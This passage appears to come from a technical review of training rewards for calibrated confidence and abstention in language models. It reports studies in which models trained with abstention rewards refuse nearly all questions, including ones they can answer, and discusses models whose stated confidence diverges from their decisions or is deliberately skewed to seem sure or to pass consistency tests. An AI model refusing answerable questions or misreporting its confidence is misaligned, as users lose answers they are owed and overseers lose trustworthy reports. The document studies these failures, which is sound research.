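Rounding to an evenly spaced scale adds much less error. On the scale from 0 to 9 that Li and colleagues also tried, neighbouring numbers are 11 percentage points apart, so rounding changes a confidence by at most about 5.6 points and adds at most 0.003 to the Brier penalty. In Llama, this scale gave an ECE of 0.061 on HotpotQA and an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.041 and 0.738 for whole percentages. Qwen was also trained on the 0-to-9 scale, but rounding can explain only a small part of its error of 0.421.

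*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) uses the coarsest useful scale, training a model to write "sure" or "unsure" after each answer. The model samples ten answers per question. It earns a point for "sure" if at least five of the ten, including the one it is labeling, share that answer's meaning, and for "unsure" if fewer do. Although the method is called fine-grained, the label shows only whether agreement reaches this cutoff. If agreement matched success probability exactly, the model would write "unsure" at 0.45 and "sure" at both 0.55 and 0.95, the same split as a three-outcome reward with a threshold of 0.5. Agreement can also be misleading, because a model that makes the same mistake ten times earns the point for writing "sure". A separate reward for correctness discourages such mistakes but doesn't change the rule for the label.

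### Several answers with a probability for each

A single confidence of 45% doesn't show whether the model has one strong alternative answer or fifty weak ones. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the three Brier penalties. Each right answer therefore adds a full point, while its confidence carries only a third of the usual penalty. That is well below the level at which a model could increase its reward by giving wrong answers on purpose.

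On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be correct, a model trained to give three answers was well calibrated on its first answer. That answer's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01, compared with 0.02 for a model trained with RLCR to give one answer. The three-answer model listed more correct diagnoses, but its first was correct less often, 43% of the time compared with 55%.

On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the three-answer model's first answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. Puri and colleagues found that the three-answer model tended to make its confidences add up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. Calibrated confidences would usually have left most of the probability for answers not on the list. The reward penalised this overconfidence, but training didn't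 remove it.

Similar checks can reveal inconsistency in a model that gives one answer at a time. If a question has only one correct answer, the confidences a model states for different answers on different attempts shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR's sums were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets its sums exceeded 100%, but by less than the accuracy-only model's. A developer could use this test even on questions whose answers nobody knows, because it doesn't require marked answers.

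### Against a three-outcome reward

Damani and colleagues made one direct comparison between RLCR and a three-outcome reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold for answering at 0.5. At test time, they told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its accuracy was 62.1%, the same as RLCR's, but its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.69.

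As the theory would suggest, the calibration error was large, since the three-outcome reward never depended on the stated number. The AUROC is more surprising because it was higher than the 0.50 found after accuracy-only training. Learning when to abstain may have made the stated number somewhat more informative, even though it was not rewarded.

But this comparison tests the three-outcome model on a task it wasn't trained for and doesn't let it abstain, which it was trained to do. The opposite test would let it abstain, withhold the RLCR model's answers whenever that model's stated confidence was below 50%, and count the right, wrong and withheld answers for each. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report such a test against a model trained at one fixed threshold, so their experiments don't show whether a model trained to state its success probability also makes better decisions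 about when to answer.

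## Whether training reaches the policy the reward favours

Under a three-outcome reward, the optimal policy answers whenever *p* is above the threshold. Training follows a gradient, so each step makes the small change to the model's parameters that raises the average reward fastest. Even after many steps, the model can be far from the optimal policy. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a three-outcome reward leads training towards a model that refuses nearly every question, including the ones it would get right.

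### Why the KL penalty fails to hold the model back

Suppose a model answers a question with probability *a* and otherwise abstains. As before, let *v* be the log-odds of answering, *v*₀ its value before training and β the weight of the KL penalty. Training changes *v* in proportion to

*a*(1 − *a*) × [(1+λ)*p* − λ − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

Inside the brackets, (1+λ)*p* − λ is the expected reward for answering, and the last term comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards the original model. The factor in front multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time.

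Training can only reinforce answers that the model samples, so the reward has less effect on an answer as it becomes rarer. The usual KL penalty also has less effect on rare answers, because it weights each response by how often the current model gives it. Developers often rely on this penalty to stop a model from drifting too far, but it weakens when the drift becomes extreme.

The total penalty is also small. If a model begins by answering 88% of the time and ends up never answering, its KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02. If each answer was losing an average of 2 points, the model gains about 1.8 points by no longer answering. A KL penalty taken in the opposite direction weights responses by how often the original model gave them, so it would grow without limit as answers disappeared. Che and colleagues show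 that this penalty would keep the answer rate from falling much below β.

### Three conditions for collapse

A small factor only slows training down. If every question had its own free parameter, the model would still move towards the right decision on each one. In Che and colleagues' analysis, a collapse into refusing everything has three conditions:

1. Answering every training question loses score on average, which means that the average *p* is below the threshold.
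2. The questions share parameters.
3. Abstaining is an action that the model can take during training.

For example, suppose λ is 4.5, which makes the threshold 0.818, and the training set has four hard questions with *p* = 0.25 for every easy one with *p* = 0.95. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. If a single parameter controls how often the model answers, the four hard questions push it down with a combined force of 12.5 and the easy one pushes it up with a force of only 0.725, so the model answers all five less often.

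The problem is hard to see in the average reward. Answering everything earns about −2.36 per question, refusing everything earns 0, and the ideal policy, which answers only the easy questions, earns 0.145. A model that goes from answering everything to refusing everything therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement. Che and colleagues prove that during this collapse the gap between the average reward and zero shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so a developer who watches only the average reward sees steady progress.

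A real model also has parameters that distinguish easy questions from hard ones, and these could eventually lead it to answer the easy ones. In the analysis, the model's confidence signal passes through a function that levels off, which limits how much the signal can raise the answer rate. Training has to increase the weight on that signal until it outweighs the general tendency to refuse. Every update is scaled by the same tiny factor, so the time this takes grows exponentially with the weight needed.

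Removing any one of the conditions prevents the collapse. If the average *p* is above the threshold, training pushes the shared parameters towards answering. In simulations with an average *p* of 0.55, the model ended up refusing everything at λ = 4.5 but followed the optimal policy at λ = 1. If questions don't share parameters, training on hard ones can't lower the answer rate on easy ones. And if the model has to answer every question, its answer rate can't fall to zero.

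The first condition may be common. When AA-Omniscience came out, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero under its rule of +1, 0 and −1. Training on such questions with the same scoring would probably push most of those models towards refusal at first. But a developer can avoid the condition by adding easier training questions or lowering the penalty λ.

### A model that refused questions it could answer

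Che and colleagues tested the prediction by training all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B with λ = 4.5. They built a mixture of short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA to meet the first condition. The model's success rate was between 15% and 35% on 80% of the questions and at least 90% on the other 20%. The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so they could measure its exact probability of answering.

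On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

The model could still answer these questions. At several points in training, the researchers forced it to answer each one 256 times, and 94% to 97% of the answers were right. In the three runs, 461, 433 and 432 of the 500 questions had success rates above the threshold at every checkpoint, according to a statistical test. By the end of training, on a fixed batch of questions, the gradient from the reward was zero and the gradient from the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

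Three control runs used the same questions, random draws and KL penalty, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three. The reward signal from the hard questions must therefore have caused the refusals on the easy ones, through the parameters they share. None of the original or control runs tried the reversed KL penalty, so they show only that the usual one failed.

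The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model once. Given the option of refusing, it initially answered only about half of the questions it could get right, yet it collapsed into refusing just as fast. Its median probability of answering fell sharply by step 10, then stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, as the theory allows. Its final median was 1.0, but the average was 0.65, so it was probably still refusing about a third of the easy questions. In the matching control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and never fell.

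A developer who stopped the 7B run at step 5,000 would have had a model that refused almost everything. It is less clear how often this would happen in ordinary training, because the two-symbol format makes the model decide before it writes any reasoning, and Che and colleagues did not test refusals in the model's own words.

### How normalising rewards changes the penalty

The experiments above compared each response's reward with the mean reward of the other responses in its group. GRPO also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which removes the error penalty when answers are rare.

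Suppose seven responses in a group of eight abstain and one answers, with λ = 4.5. If the answer is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the answer's normalised score is 0.875/0.33, or 2.65. If it is wrong, the mean is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so its score is −3.94/1.49, or −2.65. Normalisation makes the penalty as large as the reward, and would do so even if λ were 100. When one of *G* responses answers and the rest abstain, the two possible scores are ±√(*G* − 1).

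The expected score for answering is therefore 2.65 × (2*p* − 1), which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.5, so the threshold has moved from 0.818 to 0.5. When *p* is between those values, training makes answers more probable even though the rule was meant to discourage them.

This applies only while answers are rare. As they become more common, more groups contain several answers, and the size of the penalty starts to matter again. For questions between the two thresholds, the opposing effects balance at some answer rate. Che and colleagues prove that this rate shrinks in proportion to 1/*G* as groups get larger. It can still be high in groups of a practical size. The table gives results computed from every possible group of eight, for λ = 4.5, with a separate parameter for each question and no KL penalty.

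| *p* | Expected reward for answering | Expected normalised score when answers are rare | Answer rate where training settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −2.30 | −0.53 | 0% |
| 0.60 | −1.20 | +0.53 | about 21% |
| 0.70 | −0.65 | +1.06 | about 72% |
| 0.90 | +0.45 | +2.12 | 100% |

At *p* = 0.70, the model usually answers and loses an average of 0.65 points per answer. An observer who assumed that the model answers only when the stated penalty makes answering worthwhile would conclude that *p* was above 0.818.

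When all eight responses in a group are abstentions, every reward is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. If the model answers 0.1% of the time, this happens in 99.2% of groups. Some training methods discard such groups and sample new ones, but Che and colleagues prove that doing so doesn't change the reward's expected effect per sampled response.

The evidence for the moving threshold comes from exact calculation and a small experiment. In the experiment, Che and colleagues trained only a four-parameter decision rule, using fixed outputs from the 1.5B model, with penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Once the answer rate was well below 1/*G*, the size of the penalty made no difference. Their full-model runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so they don't test this effect, but they do rule it out as the cause of the collapse.

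### The same division makes stated probabilities overconfident

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that normalisation also damages training on a proper scoring rule. They rewarded models with the logarithmic score for predicting random events.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and a group contains four reports of 65% and four of 75%. If the event happens, the higher reports score 0.143 more than the lower ones. If it doesn't, they score 0.336 less. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, the two differences almost cancel, as they should for reports equally far from the true probability. But dividing by the group's standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The higher reports now score +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.4, so training favours 75%. It will then favour 80% over 75%, and so on up to the highest report available.

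The same reasoning applies to any smooth rule under which higher reports score more when the event happens and less when it doesn't. If a large group's reports lie close together, the normalised benefit of a slightly higher report is proportional to 2*p* − 1, as it is under the linear rule that gives a reward of *q* or −*q*. Normalisation makes the possible gain and loss equal in size, which removes the imbalance that a proper rule depends on.

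Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen in a simple artificial task. The questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own probability, and the model could report any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. Trained with GRPO, it reported 1% for every category with a probability below 0.5 and 99% for every category above. They also trained Qwen3-4B on real experimental results to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect the activity of a particular group of genes. Its expected calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with three methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, including GRPO without that step. GRPO also gave worse resolution, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.72.

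How far this distortion carries over to question answering depends on how much the model's answers vary. In these experiments, a single outcome decided the score of every report in a group. When a model answers a question eight times, some answers may be right and others wrong. Their scores then share one standard deviation, which mostly reflects the mix of right and wrong answers, and the distortion fades as groups get larger. It returns when the model gives the same answer every time, because all eight are then either right or wrong together.

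Che and colleagues argue that the bias normalisation adds to a reported confidence shrinks in proportion to 1/*G*. That seems mistaken for repeated answers, because Bereket and Leskovec estimated a large bias even with groups of 1,000. A developer who trains a model to state probabilities should therefore leave out the division, as Che and colleagues also recommend.

### Why other models kept answering

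*TruthRL* reported good results and no collapse with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Che and colleagues offer two main explanations. With λ = 1, the rule's own threshold is already 0.5, so normalisation can't move it. The training questions also may not have met the first condition, especially when the model could consult retrieved documents.

The results in *TruthRL* support the second explanation only in part. With documents, Llama trained for accuracy alone got most CRAG questions right, so answering every question earned a positive total score. Without documents, Llama trained this way got only 42.8% right and Qwen 35.3%, so answering every question earned a negative total score. Yet when trained on the three-outcome reward, Llama still answered 55% of the questions without documents, and Qwen answered 34%.

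All three conditions seem to have held in those runs, so they are not enough to make an ordinary language model collapse. One likely reason is that answering everything lost only about 0.14 points per question with Llama and 0.29 with Qwen, compared with about 2 in the mixture Che and colleagues built. The models could also refuse in their own words, and may have had better access to their own uncertainty than a readout that levels off would give.

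Che and colleagues also discuss the success of *TIAR*, whose abstention reward varies with the question. On one of its test sets, the model abstained only when appropriate, and on just 57% of the questions that called for abstention, so it was far from refusing every question.

Other studies have reported something like a collapse. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (*UCPO*, 2026) trained two models on mathematics using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between for expressing uncertainty. When that amount was 0.5 or more, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended up expressing uncertainty in 100% of its training responses, while Qwen3-8B almost never did. Before training, Llama averaged 19% correct on five mathematics tests and Qwen averaged 75%, so the difference in their behaviour fits the first condition.

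At 19%, however, an ideal maximiser would also refuse most of the questions. The questions Llama still answered at test time are stronger evidence of a failure. With a reward of 0.8 for uncertainty, an answer is worth giving only if *p* is above 0.8, but just 57% of Llama's answers on MATH-500 were right. Granite's complete refusal in Jha and colleagues' experiment looks similar. Both studies used GRPO, so neither can separate the effect of normalisation from that of shared parameters. Neither repeats Che and colleagues' test of whether the model could still answer the questions it refused.

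A milder problem is that changing the threshold barely changes coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* repeated *TruthRL* training with thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, using three models and three sets of questions. Coverage ranged from 19% to 92%, so none of the models stopped answering. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and questions, moving the threshold changed coverage by less than 5 percentage points. The paper cites Che and colleagues' analysis as an explanation. A simpler explanation is that models may either know a fact or not, which would leave few questions with *p* between 0.25 and 0.75. Even an ideal policy's coverage would then barely change.

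### Training a report and applying the threshold later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *q*. The developer applies the threshold *t* only when the model is in use, withholding answers whose *q* is below it. The training reward is α points for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty, with α greater than 1.

The Brier score pushes the reported confidence *q* towards *p* with a gradient of 2(*p* − *q*), which doesn't fade as the report approaches 0% or 100%. In a simulation, Che and colleagues gave all reports below a threshold of 0.75 the same score. Honest reports were still optimal, though no longer uniquely so, but the learned confidence got stuck at 0.7499 because lowering it further didn't change the score. A reward for stated confidence can therefore fail in training even if honesty is an optimal policy.

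Requiring α to exceed 1 protects accuracy. With α = 1, the reward is the same as RLCR's, and a model that is always wrong and says so gains almost nothing by improving slightly. For any α, an honest report earns (α − 1)*p* + *p*² on average. At *p* = 0.05, raising α from 1 to 2 increases the advantage of an honest attempt over a deliberate error from 0.0025 to 0.0525.

This agrees with the limit that Tan and colleagues derived, under which the Brier penalty may have at most the same weight as correctness. The two differ only at equal weights, which are safe for an ideal maximiser but give training no incentive to improve when the chance of a correct answer is zero. Extra weight on correctness may not matter much in practice, since both Damani and colleagues and Wu and colleagues trained with equal weights and found little or no loss of accuracy. Che and colleagues used α = 2 in their language-model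 runs and did not compare it with α = 1.

Neither the 1.5B model nor the 7B model collapsed. In three runs on the same mixture of questions, the 1.5B model ended up reporting confidence above the threshold on 78% to 81% of the easy questions, up from 47%. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its average Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, the 7B model finished with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier penalty of 0.05.

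The lower Brier penalties could come almost entirely from better accuracy, so they are weak evidence of how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. If the Brier and accuracy figures cover the same questions, the smaller model would get a penalty of 0.21 by reporting 69% confidence every time, and the larger one would get 0.06 by reporting 94%.

The confidence also came from a linear probe, which calculated it from the model's internal state after the model read the question and before there was any answer to judge. If the model writes its confidence instead, the number is a sampled response, so training can reinforce only numbers that the model sometimes writes, and the shrinking factor applies again. Che and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a model stuck at 0%, and consider it harmless because models usually start out overconfident. But a model that nearly always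 writes "100%" has the same problem. RLCR's successes suggest that training can overcome it, at least when the model sometimes writes lower numbers. All the runs used Qwen2.5 models and short factual questions, so the repair also needs testing on other models and tasks.

Separating answering from abstaining has some independent support. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* trains models for accuracy alone, then fits a probe to predict which answers are right and withholds the answers that score low. It compares this approach with *TruthRL*'s method at the same coverage, so the test is fairer than the comparisons between RLCR and three-outcome training. With the probe, the share of given answers that were wrong was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points.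 On the other two models, the probe did slightly worse on average.

The same study tested whether three-outcome training makes a model better at choosing which questions to decline. Of the questions that *TruthRL*'s models declined, the original models had got 84.3% wrong. For comparison, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question from the original models, without further training, and declined the questions whose answers varied most in meaning. The original models had got 84.6% of those questions wrong. When both answered the same share of questions, the trained models made fewer errors because they gave better answers, not because they were better at recognising which questions to decline.

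Zeng and colleagues keep abstention as an action. They compare right and wrong answers only with each other, and adjust the value of abstaining as the model's error rate changes. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* retrained models with this method and found that, on average, 32.0% of the answers they gave were wrong, compared with 22.6% for accuracy training with a probe at the same coverage.

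Accuracy training often made the models' own signs of confidence less informative, most of all in Llama, so the researchers had to fit the probe after training. The probe also needs answers already marked right or wrong. Because it reads the model's internal activity, its success shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model would report it truthfully in words.

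## What each scheme implies for honest reporting

Whether a model's stated confidence is honest depends on what the number is supposed to match. "True confidence" can mean at least three different things, and a model can report one faithfully while misreporting another.

### Three meanings of "true confidence"

"True confidence" can mean the success probability *p*, which is the chance that the grader marks the answer correct. It can also mean an internal state that guides what the model does, such as whether it answers or abstains, or the report that earns the highest expected reward. For an ideal maximiser under a strictly proper rule, the best report equals *p*, so it is easy to assume that all three agree.

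In the second question of the running example, *p* = 0.55. If a right answer earns the reported confidence *q* and a wrong one loses *q*, the best report is 100%, well above *p*. The model's internal state can also differ from *p*. Suppose the model gives this answer even when the penalty for an error is nine times the reward for a right answer, as if it were over 90% sure. Training on a proper score could still teach it to write "55%" beside such answers. That number would be accurate but would not describe the state behind the model's decisions, while "90%" would match those decisions but mislead the reader about how likely the answer is to be right.

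Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish measuring a model's credence, or degree of belief, from getting calibrated probabilities out of it. They quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. This may not matter to a developer who only wants useful numbers. But if a model has learned which numbers usually go with which kinds of question, nothing ensures that it will stay calibrated on a new kind, and its numbers don't explain its decisions.

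### The argument from proper scoring to honesty

A developer might argue that training on a proper score makes a model honest about its confidence. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The model has a credence that its answer is right.
2. It gives the report with the highest expected reward, as judged by that credence.
3. It has nothing else to gain or lose from the report.
4. The grader marks an answer correct exactly when it is right in the sense that matters to the reader.

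If all four premises hold and the rule is strictly proper, the model reports its credence that the answer is right, by the definition of a strictly proper rule. This report is sincere but not necessarily accurate. For example, a model with a credence of 0.9 in an answer that has *p* = 0.55 would report 90%.

### Whether models have credences

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. On this view, experiments can settle whether a model has credences.

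*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for treating a model's reported probability as a credence. The model's choices should shift systematically as the reported probability rises, and the report should include all the information about the outcome that those choices reveal. For example, suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for two groups of patients, but diagnoses the disease only in the first group. If the first group turns out to have the disease more often, the model's decisions used information that its reports left out.

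The study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. In all 16 combinations, the models' decisions contained information missing from their reports. Adding the decision to the report improved predictions of the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. The decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the reported values rose, with one clear exception.

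Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that stronger models were more coherent. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then estimated one number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other responses combined.

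The same study described a decision in three ways, by stating a probability threshold, the costs of two kinds of error, or the terms of a bet, with numbers that should all lead to the same choice. Weaker models often required more certainty when the choice was a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, stayed close to the instructed threshold in all three versions. This is good evidence that capable models have credences about outside events, but none of the prompts asked a model how likely its own answer was to be right.

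A credence can also be specific to one run of a model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then took several reports after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in reports on the same case came from differences in the reasoning. So if two runs report 45% and 70% for the same question, both reports may be sincere. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that changing the context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

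Reports can also contradict each other. Suppose a model says its answer has a 60% chance of being right and a 50% chance of being wrong. If it buys a bet on each outcome at those prices, and the winning bet pays $1, it spends $1.10 to win back exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B 14 related questions about a stock, for 100 combinations of stock and day, and searched for such bets in its answers. The average guaranteed profit from betting against the model was about 0.2% of the amount staked, and it reached 1% in six cases. Rounding could explain at most 0.005%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two possible explanations for such contradictions: the model's underlying beliefs break the laws of probability, or its reports don't express those beliefs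 faithfully.

The argument from scoring needs only one credence for each answer, so contradictions this small don't refute it, but they limit how precise that credence can be. If rewording a question moves the report by three points, it makes little sense to ask whether the model's real credence was 55% or 57%.

Keeling and Street raise the more basic objection that a single report might not be typical, because a model draws it at random from many it could have given. Averaging many reports helps, but their spread depends on sampling settings that the user chooses. The probabilities a model assigns to words don't solve this problem either, because they apply to pieces of text and not to claims. Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that credences in language models were plausible but unproven. On the pragmatic view, Smolin and Wilder's results strengthen the case that models have credences,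 but someone who thinks a credence must be a real internal cause of behaviour will want evidence from inside the model.

### Correctness or commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) looked for that evidence by testing eight models in two stages. In the first stage, each model answered a question and then, in a separate prompt, rated how likely its answer was to be right, usually on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompts in this stage did not mention abstaining. In the second stage, the model saw the question and its answer again, and chose between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know".

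Kumaran then found that the same rating predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The AUROC was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. The probability that the model had assigned to its chosen option, after adjustment on separate questions, showed no reliable difference between the two. In the four models that answered without reasoning, that probability also predicted correctness better than the ten-step rating did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65.

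A difference of 0.16 doesn't by itself show that the ratings measure anything other than correctness, because a perfectly honest model can produce a difference of 0.17. This happens if the model's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it reports each one exactly and abstains below 0.5. Its reports then predict its abstentions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but they predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.83, because answers it rates at 60%, for example, are wrong 40% of the time.

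Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing from each rating the part that the option probability could predict. In the models that didn't reason, what was left of the ten-step rating still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Kumaran concludes that the ratings contain a separate signal of readiness to commit, and are not just noisy estimates of correctness.

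That conclusion seems too strong. Kumaran wants to rule out a simpler explanation, in which the model abstains whenever its noisy rating is low. Under that explanation, the noise affects both the rating and the decision. Suppose the noise and the real signal are equally large, both follow bell curves, and the model abstains half the time. The noise alone then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness at chance. The leftover part of the rating could therefore be ordinary error in the model's estimate of its own success, which the model both reports and acts on. This kind of noise would not explain the few cases where the leftover predicted correctness somewhat worse than chance.

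The two explanations have different implications for honesty. If the leftover is error, the model sincerely reports the state that guides it, but that state is a poor estimate of *p*. If the leftover is readiness to commit, the model answers a different question from the one in the prompt. In both cases, it is a mistake to treat the rating as *p*.

Kumaran also read the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B just after it answered and before any prompt mentioned abstaining. A probe on this activity predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some difference is expected, because the decision to abstain depends only on the model and the prompt, while correctness also depends on the world. More surprisingly, the signal fell into two clear clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of the cases, close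 to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. The signal at that point was closer to a yes-or-no verdict than to a graded credence. Pushing the activity along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained, so activity along that direction has a causal effect on abstention.

An earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for the option probability, and that both measures captured only part of a richer internal state. Both studies show what stated confidence tends to track in existing models, but neither trained a model on a proper score. Running the two-stage test before and after such training would show whether a proper score ties stated confidence more closely to correctness.

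### Knowing without saying

Other researchers describe a similar gap as a failure of output. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, although their internal signals still separate right answers from wrong ones. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one family, the output of a probe trained on internal activity had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got a question right. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activity (cosine below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction).

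Miao and Ungar conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to say so. The perpendicular directions are weak evidence for this, because two probes with perpendicular directions can still give similar readings if they rely on different features that rise and fall together. The evidence is also weak because Miao and Ungar fitted the two probes to activity from different prompts.

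Yamin and colleagues also point out that researchers train probes on labeled answers. The labels add outside information, so a successful probe may find a pattern that the model itself never uses. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore require an internal representation to meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before they call it belief-like.

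Miao and Ungar's practical result is stronger. They adjusted the model's activity so that its stated confidence followed the probe, which cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The model therefore already contained the information needed for more accurate reports. But its original numbers weren't necessarily lies, because a model can contain information about its errors without using it to form a credence.

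### What the score rewards, and what else might

A scoring rule works on people because they expect a payment and choose their reports accordingly. A model in ordinary use receives no score and has only the habits that scored well in training. Yamin and colleagues think it is hard to justify assuming any particular utility function for a language model.

Training can produce accurate reports without such a motive, because averaging the score over real outcomes replaces the calculation a forecaster would do mentally. But the score depends only on the report and the outcome, not on the model's internal state. If a model acts as though it is 90% sure of answers that are right 55% of the time, a proper score gives the highest average reward for reporting 55%. Training then makes the report more accurate but less sincere, unless it also corrects the internal state that guides the model's actions.

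Even for a respondent who does calculate, a proper rule makes honesty the best choice only under further assumptions. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) lists two: the respondent is neutral about risk, and values a payment equally whatever the outcome. Suppose a point is worth twice as much to the respondent when the answer is right. If their true confidence is *p* = 0.55, their best report under any strictly proper rule is 1.10/(1.10 + 0.45), or 71%. An observer who sees "71%" can't tell this respondent from one whose true confidence is 0.71. A developer could accidentally create the same distortion by training on every right response but discarding half of the wrong ones.

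A proper score may also give a model too little reason to find out how likely it is to be right. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) makes this point about analysts whose research is costly. Suppose a model can't tell at first whether a question has *p* = 0.55 or *p* = 0.95, and the two are equally common. Under correctness minus the Brier penalty, reporting 75% on both earns 0.5625 on average, while telling them apart and reporting each *p* earns 0.6025. If the extra reasoning lowers the reward by more than 0.04, for instance through a penalty on long responses, the model does better to report 75% without it. That report is still honest, because 75% is the model's best estimate without the extra reasoning. A three-outcome reward with λ = 1 gives the model no reason to tell these questions apart, because both are worth answering.

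A forecaster may also have interests outside the score. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) gives the example of experts who protect their reputations by forecasting close to the likely consensus. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers an expert who cares what the client decides and so has a reason to skew the forecast. A model is in a similar position if another part of its training rewards it for sounding sure. Miao and Ungar cite findings that training on human preferences pushes stated confidence towards certainty.

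Suppose being believed is worth *s* times the reported confidence, on top of correctness minus the Brier penalty. The expected total is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)² + *sq*, which is highest at

*q* = *p* + *s*/2.

With *s* = 0.2, a model with *p* = 0.55 reports 65%, because it loses 0.01 in score but gains 0.02 from being believed. Under any smooth proper rule, a small lie loses very little score, so even a weak outside incentive changes the report. A developer who knows *s* can cancel the incentive by subtracting *sq* from the reward, a simple case of what *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* calls a compensation rule. If the developer's estimate of *s* is wrong by 0.1, the report is still off by five percentage points.

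A three-outcome reward gives a model less opportunity to distort its confidence than a scored report does. If giving an answer earns an extra 0.2 when λ = 1, the confidence cutoff for answering falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the model's responses change only on questions where its confidence is between those values. Under the scored report, every stated confidence up to 90% rises by ten points.

None of the consistency tests would detect skilful misreporting. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated model could pass theirs while deceiving on purpose. Passing shows only that the reports and choices could have come from someone who held the reported beliefs.

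### When the grader is wrong

A proper score elicits the chance of being marked correct. Let *y* be the chance that the answer is true, *m* the share of true answers that the grader rejects, and *n* the share of false answers that it accepts. Then

*p* = *y*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *y*)*n*.

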